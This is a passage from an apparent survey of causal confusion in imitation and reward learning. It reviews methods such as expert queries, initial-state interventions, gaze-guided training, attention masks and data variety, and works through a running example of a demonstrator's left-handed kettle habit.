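De Haan and colleagues tried both searches on MountainCar and Hopper with the previous action added to the input. Within tens of episodes, running the policies brought the reward close to that of a policy trained without the previous action. The researchers checked that the search had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper, but its learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly, so the previous action apparently didn't mislead it.

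DAgger, the most widely used remedy for distribution shift in cloning, also relies on expert queries. It lets the current policy act, asks the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, adds her answers to the training data and trains again. If a cloned car sits still at a green light, the expert labels those moments "accelerate", and the next policy has examples to learn from. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach rewards similar to those of the subset search. The subset search needed far fewer because each answer only has to help choose among policies that the network has already learned. However, DAgger can teach a response that none of those policies has. The subset search's queries also closed only part of the gap, and adversarial imitation, with its 1,500 episodes, did better on Hopper.

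In the Atari games, individual pixels don't correspond to causes or nuisances, so the researchers first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Even 30 numbers have about a billion subsets. Compression alone reduced the reward somewhat, but running the policies then removed all of the effect of the printed action in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. To see what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers replaced the discarded numbers with random ones and reconstructed the screen. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable.

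Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A Pong policy could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball on the few frames that decide the point.

Both searches also depend on inputs that separate causes from nuisances. To test this, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input mixed the previous action with the car's state. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the original ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the original ones. No subset of the mixed inputs removes the previous action without also removing information that the policy needs, and a robot's camera images mix information in much the same way.

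### What happens to a habit

The woman lifts the kettle with her left hand in 99 of her 100 recordings, so the left hand is the best prediction for all eight policies, even the one that receives no input. The policies never disagree about the hand, so the algorithm has no basis for querying her about it, and if it did, she would repeat the habit. Comparing returns doesn't help either, because all eight policies fail if a box on the counter blocks every left-handed lift.

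Other habits depend on an input. Suppose she wipes the counter whenever the sponge is in view. The sponge does cause the wiping, so her answers confirm the link and the expert-query search keeps the sponge as an input. Comparing returns rules it out only if wiping lowers the return, for example because the tea has to be ready within five minutes. Without a deadline, the policies with and without the sponge get the same return.

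This search can also remove too much. If the demonstrator wants a clean counter but the return rewards only making tea, a deadline makes the search drop the sponge, and the robot leaves the counter dirty. The search can't discover which of her regular behaviors are goals, because whoever defined the return has already decided that.

### Changing only the start

Running a policy requires a return, and querying an expert takes the expert's time. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs no policy runs or expert queries after the demonstrations are complete. The engineers only need to choose where each demonstration begins.

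Setting the starting state of a drive at random removes correlations between the road, the brake light and the driver's foot, because at the first moment only the way the scene was set up can correlate them. Later in the drive, the same earlier events have affected all three, so nearly everything correlates with everything else.

The method places the system in a random starting state, lets the expert act, and repeats this many times. For each input O and each variable S of the starting state, it tests whether S is statistically related to the first value of O and whether S is statistically related to any of the expert's actions in the next H steps. If some S passes both tests, the policy keeps O. Otherwise, the method masks O. Suppose an engineer starts a car at random distances from a pedestrian. The distance is related to what the camera shows of the pedestrian and to whether the driver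 brakes within the next few steps, so the policy keeps the camera's view of the pedestrian. The distance is unrelated to whether the brake light is on at the start, so the method masks the light.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks a true cause. The proof assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the expert attends only to inputs that reflect the underlying state, and that she reacts within H steps. It also assumes that every starting state is possible and that some technical smoothness conditions hold. The method is not guaranteed to mask every input that isn't a cause. For example, if a kettle of hot water fogged the window at once, the temperature would be related to both the fog and the pouring, and the method would keep the fog.

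Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, using optimal controllers as the experts. In CartPole, a square in the corner of the image changed between green and red with the expert's last action. In Reacher, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques. A network compressed the images into separate factors before the test. It found three factors in CartPole, and the method masked only the one that carried the square's color. The masked policies did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. In CartPole they came close to policies trained with the cue covered by hand, but in Reacher a gap remained, which the researchers attribute to imperfect separation of the factors.

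A method guaranteed never to mask true causes will also preserve habits. For example, the sponge is a true cause of the wiping, so the method will leave it in.

### Exceptions already in the data

Sometimes the recordings already contain the informative cases, but the learner trains on them too rarely. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding such cases without querying anyone. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded actions and rewards, without letting it try actions itself. The method trains several networks to estimate how good each action is, sampling more often the recorded moments where their estimates disagree.

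One test uses a grid world in which a car queues at a traffic light. A tile turns yellow whenever the car in front is stopped, like a brake light, and following the tile gives the right action in 98 percent of the data. It fails, for example, when the learner's car is first in the queue at a red light. Adding the tile made training with ordinary sampling take four times as many steps, but active sampling with the tile did about as well as ordinary sampling without it. In a maze test, 6,000 recordings had the goal in the top right corner and 200 had it in a random place. Active sampling matched ordinary sampling's best result on random goals in half the steps, though the final rewards were similar.

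In Enduro with the previous action shown on the screen, the final reward was about 40 percent higher with active sampling. Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro after trying 20 Atari games, only a few of which produced causal confusion in their learner. Showing the previous action therefore causes confusion less reliably than the 2019 results might suggest.

Active sampling cannot supply an exception that nobody recorded, and a recorded exception does not always show whether a behavior is a habit or a goal. One of the woman's 100 recordings is right-handed. Showing it to a reward learner more often would lower the weight on using her left hand by the same amount whether or not she cared which hand she used.

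### The same person in other environments

A reward learner can instead observe a person in environments chosen to distinguish between the possible rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each leaves behavior unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. An experimenter who can build any environment can remove the remaining ambiguity.

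Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent takes the gamble at a 50 percent chance of the best state but refuses it at 25 percent, the certain state is worth between 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The next round offers a 37.5 percent chance. Each round halves the uncertainty, and one environment can test all the states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 1 percent, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven for the worst and seven for the values in between.

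Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who can only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their algorithm repeatedly picked the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions that were still possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any cell was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5.

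*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to learn rewards that also apply to new tasks. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses the environments in which human experts give demonstrations, and warns that even unlimited demonstrations in a fixed environment may not be enough to identify the reward.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so their method would treat a habit as part of the reward. New environments help distinguish the habit from the goal only if the agent drops the habit in them.

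### Choosing what to compare

People can also judge behavior they would never produce themselves. Tien and colleagues recommend using active queries to separate causes from correlates in learned rewards, though new comparisons did not fix their own policies. The outcome depends largely on which comparisons the learner requests.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that designs both the clips and the scene. The method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It draws several quite different sets of weights from this distribution, plans the best behavior for each, and finds the pair of behaviors whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. An outer search repeats these steps in different imagined scenes and keeps the best scene.

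The tea example shows why the scene matters. Suppose two rewards are initially equally likely. One counts only success, with a weight of 3.89. The other, fitted to the woman's demonstrations, adds 4.60 for the left hand. The table gives the probability that she picks the first clip of each pair under the softmax model, and how much her choice reveals on average.

| Clips compared | If only success counts | If the hand counts too | Information |
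|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed success, left-handed failure | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Left-handed success, right-handed success | 50% | 99% | 0.28 bits |
| Left-handed failure, right-handed success | 2% | 67% | 0.40 bits |

In an ordinary kitchen, planning the best behavior for each reward never pairs a left-handed failure with a right-handed success, because failing is not optimal under either reward. If a box blocks left-handed lifts, a left-handed failure becomes optimal under the fitted reward, while a right-handed success is optimal under the other. A search over scenes could therefore produce this pair by adding the box.

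With simulated users, the correlation between the true and learned rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for choosing a delivery route. It leveled off at around 0.6 for a method whose queries used variations on the current best guess. Tung and colleagues also had 25 people answer six comparisons per task with each method. The median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task, compared with 0.75 for a method that used random scenes, and 0.78 for the delivery route, compared with 0.57. The difference for the coffee task was not statistically significant.

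The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known preference in six answers, but not how well the method separates their own preferences from their habits.

A learner can also ask the demonstrator about a feature directly, such as whether she would mind if the robot used its right gripper. If people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten, a single answer gives odds of 9 to 1. The reasons that Hwang and colleagues attached to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", provide similar information without a separate question. But someone has to think of the feature first. *CRED* also takes its features from a list drawn up in advance, so if the position of the kettle's handle isn't on the list, no choice of clips will give it a weight.

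### A query for the left-handed demonstrator

The box can also test the woman's own behavior. The evening before, someone tells her that the box will be there and that lifting with her left hand won't work, and asks her to think about how she will make the tea. The notice should lead her to make a new plan instead of acting from habit.

She can then lift with her right hand and make tea, or try with her left and fail. If only success counts, the softmax model gives switching to her right hand a probability of 0.98. Under the fitted reward, failing with the left hand is worth 4.60 and succeeding with the right is worth 3.89, so the probability of switching is 0.33. If she switches, the odds that only success counts go from even to 0.98/0.33, or about 3 to 1. After three independent switches, the odds are about 26 to 1, a probability of 96 percent.

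A refusal to switch would be much stronger evidence. It has a probability of 0.67 under the fitted reward and 0.02 if only success counts, so a single refusal gives odds of 33 to 1 that she values the hand.

These figures assume that planning removes the habit completely. Suppose she forgets the box on 30 percent of mornings and acts from habit, as the fitted reward would predict. Three switches then give odds of 13 to 1 instead of 26 to 1, but the evidence from a refusal falls from 33 to 1 to 3 to 1. An experimenter who sees her reach with her left hand should therefore check that she remembered the box before concluding that she likes using it.

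The switches also have to be independent. If she decides on Monday to use her right hand and repeats that decision on Tuesday and Wednesday, the three mornings provide little more evidence than one. Moving the box or changing the kettle would give her a reason to decide again.

Even then, the query tests only for the strong preference implied by the fitted reward. If using the left hand were worth 1 to her instead of 4.60, she would still switch 95 percent of the time, and three switches would leave the odds at 1.1 to 1. To detect a mild preference, the experimenter needs a choice in which she loses little by using the left hand, but then she also has little reason to plan.

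### What the answers cost

The most obvious drawback of queries is the expert time they take. If each answer takes five seconds, 20,000 DAgger queries take about 28 hours. The tea query takes only three mornings, but it settles one feature of one person's behavior, and her neighbor would need a separate query. Designed comparisons save human time but require more computation, since *CRED* has to plan behavior for many possible rewards in many possible scenes to produce a single question.

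Some tests are also unsafe. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches. They propose running the policies instead in such cases, but this would still be dangerous on a real road. Half of all input subsets leave out the pedestrian, so at the start of the search about half of the trial drives would use a policy that ignores pedestrians. A simulator avoids the danger, but it must reproduce the cues that mislead the policy.

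The error that is hardest to notice comes from explanations that nobody listed. Suppose the woman's right wrist is sore, so she tries with her left hand despite the box. The calculation gives odds of 33 to 1 that she values using that hand, because it can only divide the probability between the two explanations it was given. A robot that acted on this would avoid its right gripper, although her reason for avoiding her right hand doesn't apply to it. She might also move the box and lift the kettle with her left hand as usual. Neither explanation included that option, and a program that recorded only which hand she used would count it as a refusal to switch.

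## Showing the learner which parts of a scene matter

Some methods give the learner extra information during training instead of testing rival explanations. This information may be where the demonstrator looked or which objects she named. Other methods alter the recordings so that an irrelevant cue no longer predicts the right action. Nearly all of this work concerns policies trained by behavioral cloning.

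### Hidden objects and a player's gaze

An early method, OREO, comes from the 2021 follow-up that printed the previous action on the screen as a number in 27 Atari games. A network assigns each part of a game image one of a fixed set of codes, and parts that show the same object tend to share a code. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the image with those codes. A policy that relies only on the printed number fails whenever it is hidden, so training pushes the policy to use other objects too. But OREO has no information about which objects matter. It can hide the ball as well as the number, and the policy can still use the number whenever it is visible.

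*GABRIL* supplies this information with an eye tracker. The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, including where they looked. For each frame, they made a map with a bright spot where the player was looking and fainter, wider spots for where she looked just before and after. The policy network has a map of its own, which shows how strongly its last image-processing layer responds to each part of the screen. Training minimizes

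loss(action) + λ · ‖network map − gaze map‖²

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The second term penalizes strong responses to places the player ignored. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

The table gives the average improvement over plain cloning across the 15 games.

| Method | Ordinary screen | Previous action on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
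| Both together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Gaze helped most when there was a planted cue to ignore, but it did not cancel the cue's effect. In Qbert, adding the previous action as a cue lowered GABRIL's score by 37 percent and plain cloning's by 58 percent. In UpNDown with the cue, GABRIL scored 4,274 and plain cloning 4,270. In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by about 8 percent on both familiar and new routes. The researchers trained only one model per method in CARLA.

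The method is not designed for policies that copy past actions. Successive frames show both the speed of the car ahead and the driver's own last action, and a map of where the driver looked can't separate the two.

### Markers, spoken reasons and a bowl beside the cup

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimeters to the left of the cup. If c and b are the positions of the cup and the bowl in centimeters, measured from left to right, the robot can fit the demonstrations perfectly by reaching for c, b + 20, or any weighted average of the two. If someone then moves the bowl 30 centimeters to the left or right, a robot that weights the two equally misses the cup by 15 centimeters.

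Dai and colleagues express this as a linear regression. Let the matrix Z contain the robot's inputs and W the correct weights, so that the demonstrated actions are ZW. For any V with ZV = 0, the weights W + V fit the demonstrations equally well. They fail only when new inputs break the pattern, making ZV nonzero. The argument requires one input to be an exact linear function of the others, although Dai and colleagues write that any correlation between inputs has this effect. If the gap between cup and bowl varied slightly, enough error-free demonstrations would determine the weights.

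They also claim that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of features. But their own variance formula makes the total squared error in the weights proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples, so the requirement would grow only linearly.

One remedy is to have the demonstrator explain why she acts as she does. She sticks small markers on the relevant objects and describes what she is doing, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the objects she marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of the image. One network learns the actions from these masked images, and part of it also learns to predict the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

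In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot with the markers and speech and five minutes without them. They gave about nine demonstrations with the extra information and eleven without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of this data. The robot brought the cup to the coffee machine in more than 77 percent of tests with CIVIL and about 40 percent with plain cloning.

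Some of the gain may come from greater precision, since failures to pick up the cup fell from 48 to 15 percent even though the cup always started in the same place. A simulated test is also hard to interpret. After 120 demonstrations with a block at the left or right of a table, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the center, while the other methods did so less than 20 percent of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes with the block's position labeled, so at least one of its networks had probably seen the block near the center before.

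### Masks that guide attention

Asking every demonstrator for labels becomes expensive. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to predict which regions matter, given an image and an instruction. To create the training data, annotators mark the relevant regions in one frame of a recording, and software extends the marks to the other frames. The resulting masks always include the robot.

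Sun and colleagues use the masks to adapt large robot policies to new tasks. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into actions and are built on a network pretrained on images and text. The model spreads its attention over image patches, and an extra loss sums the squared differences between each patch's share of the attention and its share of the mask. If four patches get 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the attention and the mask is split equally between the first two, the loss is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.50.

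This loss often worked against learning the actions. In one run, the two training signals conflicted on 11,152 of 20,000 steps, and each time the method removed the conflicting part of the attention signal. Such conflict is to be expected if irrelevant regions help predict the recorded actions.

One of the four models the researchers tested was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. When they put three to five unrelated objects on the table in eight simulated tasks, its average success rate was 41 percent after ordinary training and 71 percent with the masks. Without the extra objects, the masks raised the average from 83 to 88 percent. On a real robot with new distractions, they raised the average over five tasks from 27 to 53 percent.

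These results show that the masks make a policy less easily distracted. They are weaker evidence about causal confusion, because the added objects were new and had never predicted the right action. Sun and colleagues also report that the model's attention matched human-drawn masks far better after training, but they had trained it to do something close to that.

### Changing what accompanies the task

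A crossed test gives more direct evidence because it pairs a task with the cue that accompanied a different task in training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used one with two groups of simulated tasks. In training, the camera showed one group only from the left and the other only from the right. In the test, the researchers swapped the views and measured how often the robot did the task it was told to do. They also measured its "shortcut degree", the tendency to do the task previously seen from that view.

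The DILL method starts with altered copies of robot videos that differ in viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. One network learns to produce the same description for every copy of a clip, so it has to leave out whatever the alterations changed. A second network learns to describe the alteration itself. The policy then learns to predict the first network's description of the next few moments. It chooses actions using both this prediction and a description of the current scene, which is also trained to exclude appearance.

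| Policy | Success in the crossed test | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts the future, including appearance | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts the future without appearance | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full method | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Predicting the future barely helped until the researchers removed appearance from the prediction. A real-robot test that crossed views and tasks supports the interpretation that removing appearance helped more than predicting the future. Success rose from 29.7 percent with plain cloning to 80.2 percent with DILL, but a version that described the present instead of the future reached 83.3 percent. Neither version ever did the task previously paired with the view.

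Altered videos alone were not enough either. In a separate benchmark that changed the camera, lighting, background and image noise, a cloned policy trained on the same altered videos succeeded 38.2 percent of the time, while DILL succeeded 69.1 percent of the time. However, OpenVLA-OFT, a rival model, did better than DILL when only the background changed (93.6 against 70.0 percent) and when nothing changed (95.3 against 81.6 percent). Kim and colleagues warn that removing appearance too thoroughly can discard information a task needs, since a background that is incidental in one scene may matter in another.

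They also list demonstrators' styles among the correlations the method doesn't cover. A computer can replace the tiles behind the woman's kettle without changing anything else. To treat her use of her left hand the same way, the method would need matching clips that differ only in which hand she uses.

In *PERTURBOT*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) alter the training data for π0.5 to target three misleading cues. In successful recordings, the target fills the view of the robot's wrist camera as the gripper approaches, so the policy may reach for whatever is closest to that camera. If the recordings only show the robot picking up a bowl, the robot may pick it up even when told to push it. And because a lift follows every grasp, the robot may lift even after closing its gripper on nothing.

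Liu and colleagues paste distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, so the recorded action is still correct. They add captions that name the object, its position and the operation. They also add pieces of random motion and failed attempts, and label each piece with what the robot actually did. The table gives results for a task in which the robot must put a named object into a named container.

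| Training | Success | Reached for a nearby distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gain from 42 to 84 percent is much too large to be chance. Without the wrist camera, the robot was best at ignoring distractors but worst at the task. The robot trained with PerturBot still picked up the same nearby object in 90 percent of trials when the instruction named it, so it had not simply learned to ignore such objects.

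Both the placement of the distractors and the detail in the instructions affected success. Success was 40 percent when the researchers pasted distractors anywhere in the wrist camera's view, including in the gripper's path, and 52 percent when they kept them off the path. Rewording the instructions without adding detail gave 44 percent, compared with 54 percent for the detailed captions.

Liu and colleagues explain the limits of their method with information theory. Let d be the robot's decision, s the cue and e the evidence that should settle the decision. I(d; e | s) measures how many bits e adds about d for a learner that already has s. It is zero if the cue and the evidence always agree, but pasted distractors can break that agreement. It is also zero if the decision never varies. If every recorded grasp leads to a lift, no caption can teach the robot to reopen its gripper, so someone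 has to record a robot reopening it.

The woman's use of her left hand is nearly such a case. She uses it in 99 of the 100 recordings, so the choice of hand contains only 0.08 bits of information, and even perfect evidence about it could add no more than that. The detailed captions name the hand that acts, which might let an owner ask the robot to use its right hand. But the robot would have only one recording of a right-handed lift to learn from, and without such a request it would keep using its left hand.

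### Keeping what holds for everyone

Recordings from several people contain the variation that one person's recordings lack. A method can group the data by person or by kitchen and keep only the features that predict the action, or the reward, in the same way in every group. Sun and colleagues describe a general machine-learning version, invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a predictor that works in some environments but not in others. If fog predicts pouring in the woman's kitchen but not in a well-ventilated one, such a method should discard fog as a feature and keep boiling water.

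Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar applied the idea to cloned policies in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2021), using demonstrations from several environments. Dai and colleagues cite this paper and object that people then have to demonstrate in many settings, which slows learning. The 2023 work on causal invariance in adversarial imitation, described earlier, applies a similar idea to a learned reward.

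Suppose the woman and two neighbors each record 100 attempts at making tea. The table shows how often each feature occurs, followed by the weight it would get in a reward fitted to that person alone, calculated as before.

| Feature | The woman | First neighbor | Second neighbor | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hot cup of tea | 98%, 3.89 | 98%, 3.89 | 98%, 3.89 | Yes |
| Kettle in the left hand | 99%, 4.60 | 5%, −2.94 | 10%, −2.20 | No |
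| Milk added last | 99%, 4.60 | 99%, 4.60 | 99%, 4.60 | Yes |
| Handle put back to the left | 95%, 2.94 | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 | No |

Invariance removes the left-handed habit because its weight changes sign between homes. Pooling the recordings would remove it less cleanly. Across all 300 attempts, 38 percent are left-handed, so the reward would give the left hand a weight of −0.49, a mild preference for the right hand that reflects the majority's habit.

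The learner still keeps the custom of adding milk last because all three people share it, and still gives it more weight than the tea. More recordings from the same town would only reinforce the custom. Recordings from a town where people add the milk first would lead the learner to drop it, but varied recordings can also make the learner drop behavior that people want. For example, if the groups were drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road, a learner that kept only what was invariant across groups would discard the rule about which side to use, unless it had the country as an input.

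The last row of the table shows the same problem within one town. The woman wants the handle on the left, where she can reach it, and her neighbors don't care. A learner that keeps only what is invariant across people discards her wish along with her habit, since both are hers alone. The learner therefore can't reliably tell whether anyone wants a pattern from how many people share it.

### Whether people look at what matters, or can name it

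Methods that use gaze or speech could in principle learn what a particular person considers relevant, but they assume that people look at what matters or can name it. The formal argument in *GABRIL* assumes that changing a nuisance cue does not change where the expert looks. *GABRIL* acknowledges that this can fail because experts get distracted, and it discarded recordings in which a player was distracted or played badly. It also seems to have added the previous action to the training images after the games, in which case the players could not have looked at it. Both choices made the assumption more likely to hold in the experiments than in ordinary use.

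A driver who habitually glances at the dashboard would put the brake light in her gaze map. The woman who wipes the counter whenever she sees the sponge probably looks at it first. If so, her gaze would correctly mark the sponge as a cause of her wiping, but would give no evidence about whether she cares if the counter is clean. Gaze can also miss a real cause, such as the sound of boiling water.

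Dai and colleagues note that people describing a task aloud might also forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. Forgetting is the more serious mistake with their method, because an essential object that nobody mentions or marks is removed from the masked images, whereas an irrelevant object that someone mentions stays in the picture and can mislead the policy just as it could without masking. If the woman says "pick up the kettle" and takes the lit stove beside it for granted, the policy learns to reach for the kettle from images that don't show the stove.

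The study with ten people is an easy test of this, because the task had two relevant objects, the cup and the coffee machine, and eight of the participants had interacted with robots before. It is less clear how well people would do with a long recipe or with things that are hard to put into words. Sun and colleagues face a similar problem, since their annotators may be biased and may be unsure which regions matter.

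Even a perfect mask only determines which parts of the image the policy uses. The policy can still use a relevant feature in the wrong way, as with the spoon behind the patient's head. A good mask for making tea would hide the fog and the tiles but leave the robot's arms visible, so a policy trained on the woman's demonstrations would still lift the kettle with its left arm.

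## Whether more data and larger models help

Masks, markers and specially altered recordings all take work, so developers may hope that scale will make them unnecessary. Scale can mean more recordings of the same kind, more varied recordings, a larger or better pretrained model, or more optimization of a learned reward. These should have quite different effects on a nuisance cue such as the fogged window.

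More recordings from the woman's kitchen mostly repeat the link between fog and pouring, so the fog rule stays about as accurate as before. Recordings in which the fog varies independently of the pouring can break the link.

A better pretrained model may detect the real cause more reliably, which makes the cue less useful. In the braking example, the pedestrian detector errs on 5 percent of steps, and the most accurate rule never starts to brake while the brake light is off. Now let the detector's error rate be e. With the light off, the driver starts to brake on 100 steps and doesn't brake on 8,900. When the detector fires, braking is therefore the better guess if

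100(1 − e) > 8,900e

which holds when e is below about 1.1 percent. With a detector that good, the most accurate rule ignores the light, although training doesn't necessarily find the most accurate rule.

Stronger optimization does not change the reward, but it increases the effect of the reward's errors on behavior. In the kitchen with the lit stove, for example, the softmax policy sometimes made tea, but a policy that always chose the option with the highest reward never did.

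### More recordings of the same kind

In the PerturBot experiments, Liu and colleagues tested directly whether more data helps. They trained the robot model π0.5 on between 125 and 1,000 demonstrations of putting a named object into a named container, keeping the number of training steps fixed.

| Training | Demonstrations | Success | Reached for a nearby distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
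|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| PerturBot | 125 | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| PerturBot | 1,000 | 96% | 14% | 18% |

With ordinary training, eight times as many demonstrations raised success by 18 points but lowered the two failure rates by only 8 and 6 points. The demonstrations varied, since each layout drew its objects and containers from a pool of 100 items, but new objects don't change the misleading patterns in the wrist camera's view and in the lift after every grasp.

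A developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady progress. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score that compares a policy's predicted actions before and after an edit to its input. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object out of the gripper's way, and others should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different object. A policy scores well only if it responds correctly to both kinds. As the number of demonstrations increased from 125 to 1,000, the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.25 with ordinary training and from 0.36 to 0.66 with PerturBot. Across 36 trained policies, the score's rank correlation with avoiding these failures was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for task success.

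More of the same data improves skill but does little to stop a learner from relying on a cue that every recording shares. It can even harm a reward learner, because more recordings of one habit make its incorrect weight estimate more certain.

### Variety that breaks the link

The best case for scale comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one set of experiments, they trained policies to pour water or put a computer mouse on its pad, then tested them in new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling cut the shortfall by about the same fraction.

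Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and 64 objects, performance leveled off at about 800 of the 6,400 demonstrations. The researchers recommend 32 environments with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per environment. Four people following this plan collected the data for two more tasks in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in about 90 percent of trials in new environments. Further improvement looks likely to require many more environments. The mouse policy scored 0.93 with 32 environments, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191, though the researchers did not test this.

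These results are good evidence that variety weakens cues like the blue tiles, which can't guide a policy through 32 different rooms. However, each policy had only one task, so it could never infer the wrong task from the scenery.

That mistake becomes possible when a policy learns many tasks from recordings made in different laboratories. Open X-Embodiment combines many such datasets into a collection of more than a million robot recordings. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on this collection. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

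Their explanation starts with two equally large datasets that have no tasks and no camera viewpoints in common. Within each dataset, the task u and the viewpoint v vary independently. The link between them in the combined data is

normalized mutual information = 2 · I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I(u; v) is the number of bits of information that the viewpoint gives about the task, and H is entropy. C is the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and the viewpoints within each of the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is one third.

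The formula makes variety within each dataset look somewhat more effective than it is. I(u; v) is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always reveals which dataset a recording came from. A policy needs three bits to choose among eight tasks, so it has to get the other two from the instruction. But it could follow instructions perfectly within each dataset's four tasks and still never do a task when the viewpoint is the one from the other dataset. Removing the shortcut altogether requires overlap between the datasets.

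Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier model from the company that makes π0.5. They filmed one object from one camera position and another object from a second position, then tested the robot with the positions swapped. They measured how often it succeeded and how strongly it tended to do the task originally paired with each camera position.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in the crossed test |
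|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Nobody filmed either of the original objects from the other position, so the robot apparently learned from the third object that the camera's position doesn't matter. If the third object makes up half of the recordings from each position, the normalized mutual information between object and camera position falls from 1 to 0.4. A control with as many extra recordings of the original pairs would make the result more convincing, but the PerturBot figures suggest that those recordings wouldn't have helped much.

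Variety can also strengthen a shortcut. In a simulation with MiniVLA, a smaller model, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint, and success in the crossed test fell to zero. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is 0.46 when two viewpoints each cover five tasks, but 1 when each of ten viewpoints identifies a single task. A company that asks every contributor to film one chore in one room would create the same pattern, however many contributors it hires.

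Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of task and scene variety in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They pretrained a policy separately on three samples, each a tenth of a dataset with over a million recordings, then adapted it to four tasks. The sample with some recordings of every task led to an average score of 0.46. The sample with only the most relevant tasks led to 0.36, even though more of its recordings contained the skills the four tasks needed (71 against 59 percent). The sample from only a tenth of the scenes led to 0.33. These results support collecting data from many tasks and scenes, but the tests didn't pair a task with another task's cue.

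### More driving data

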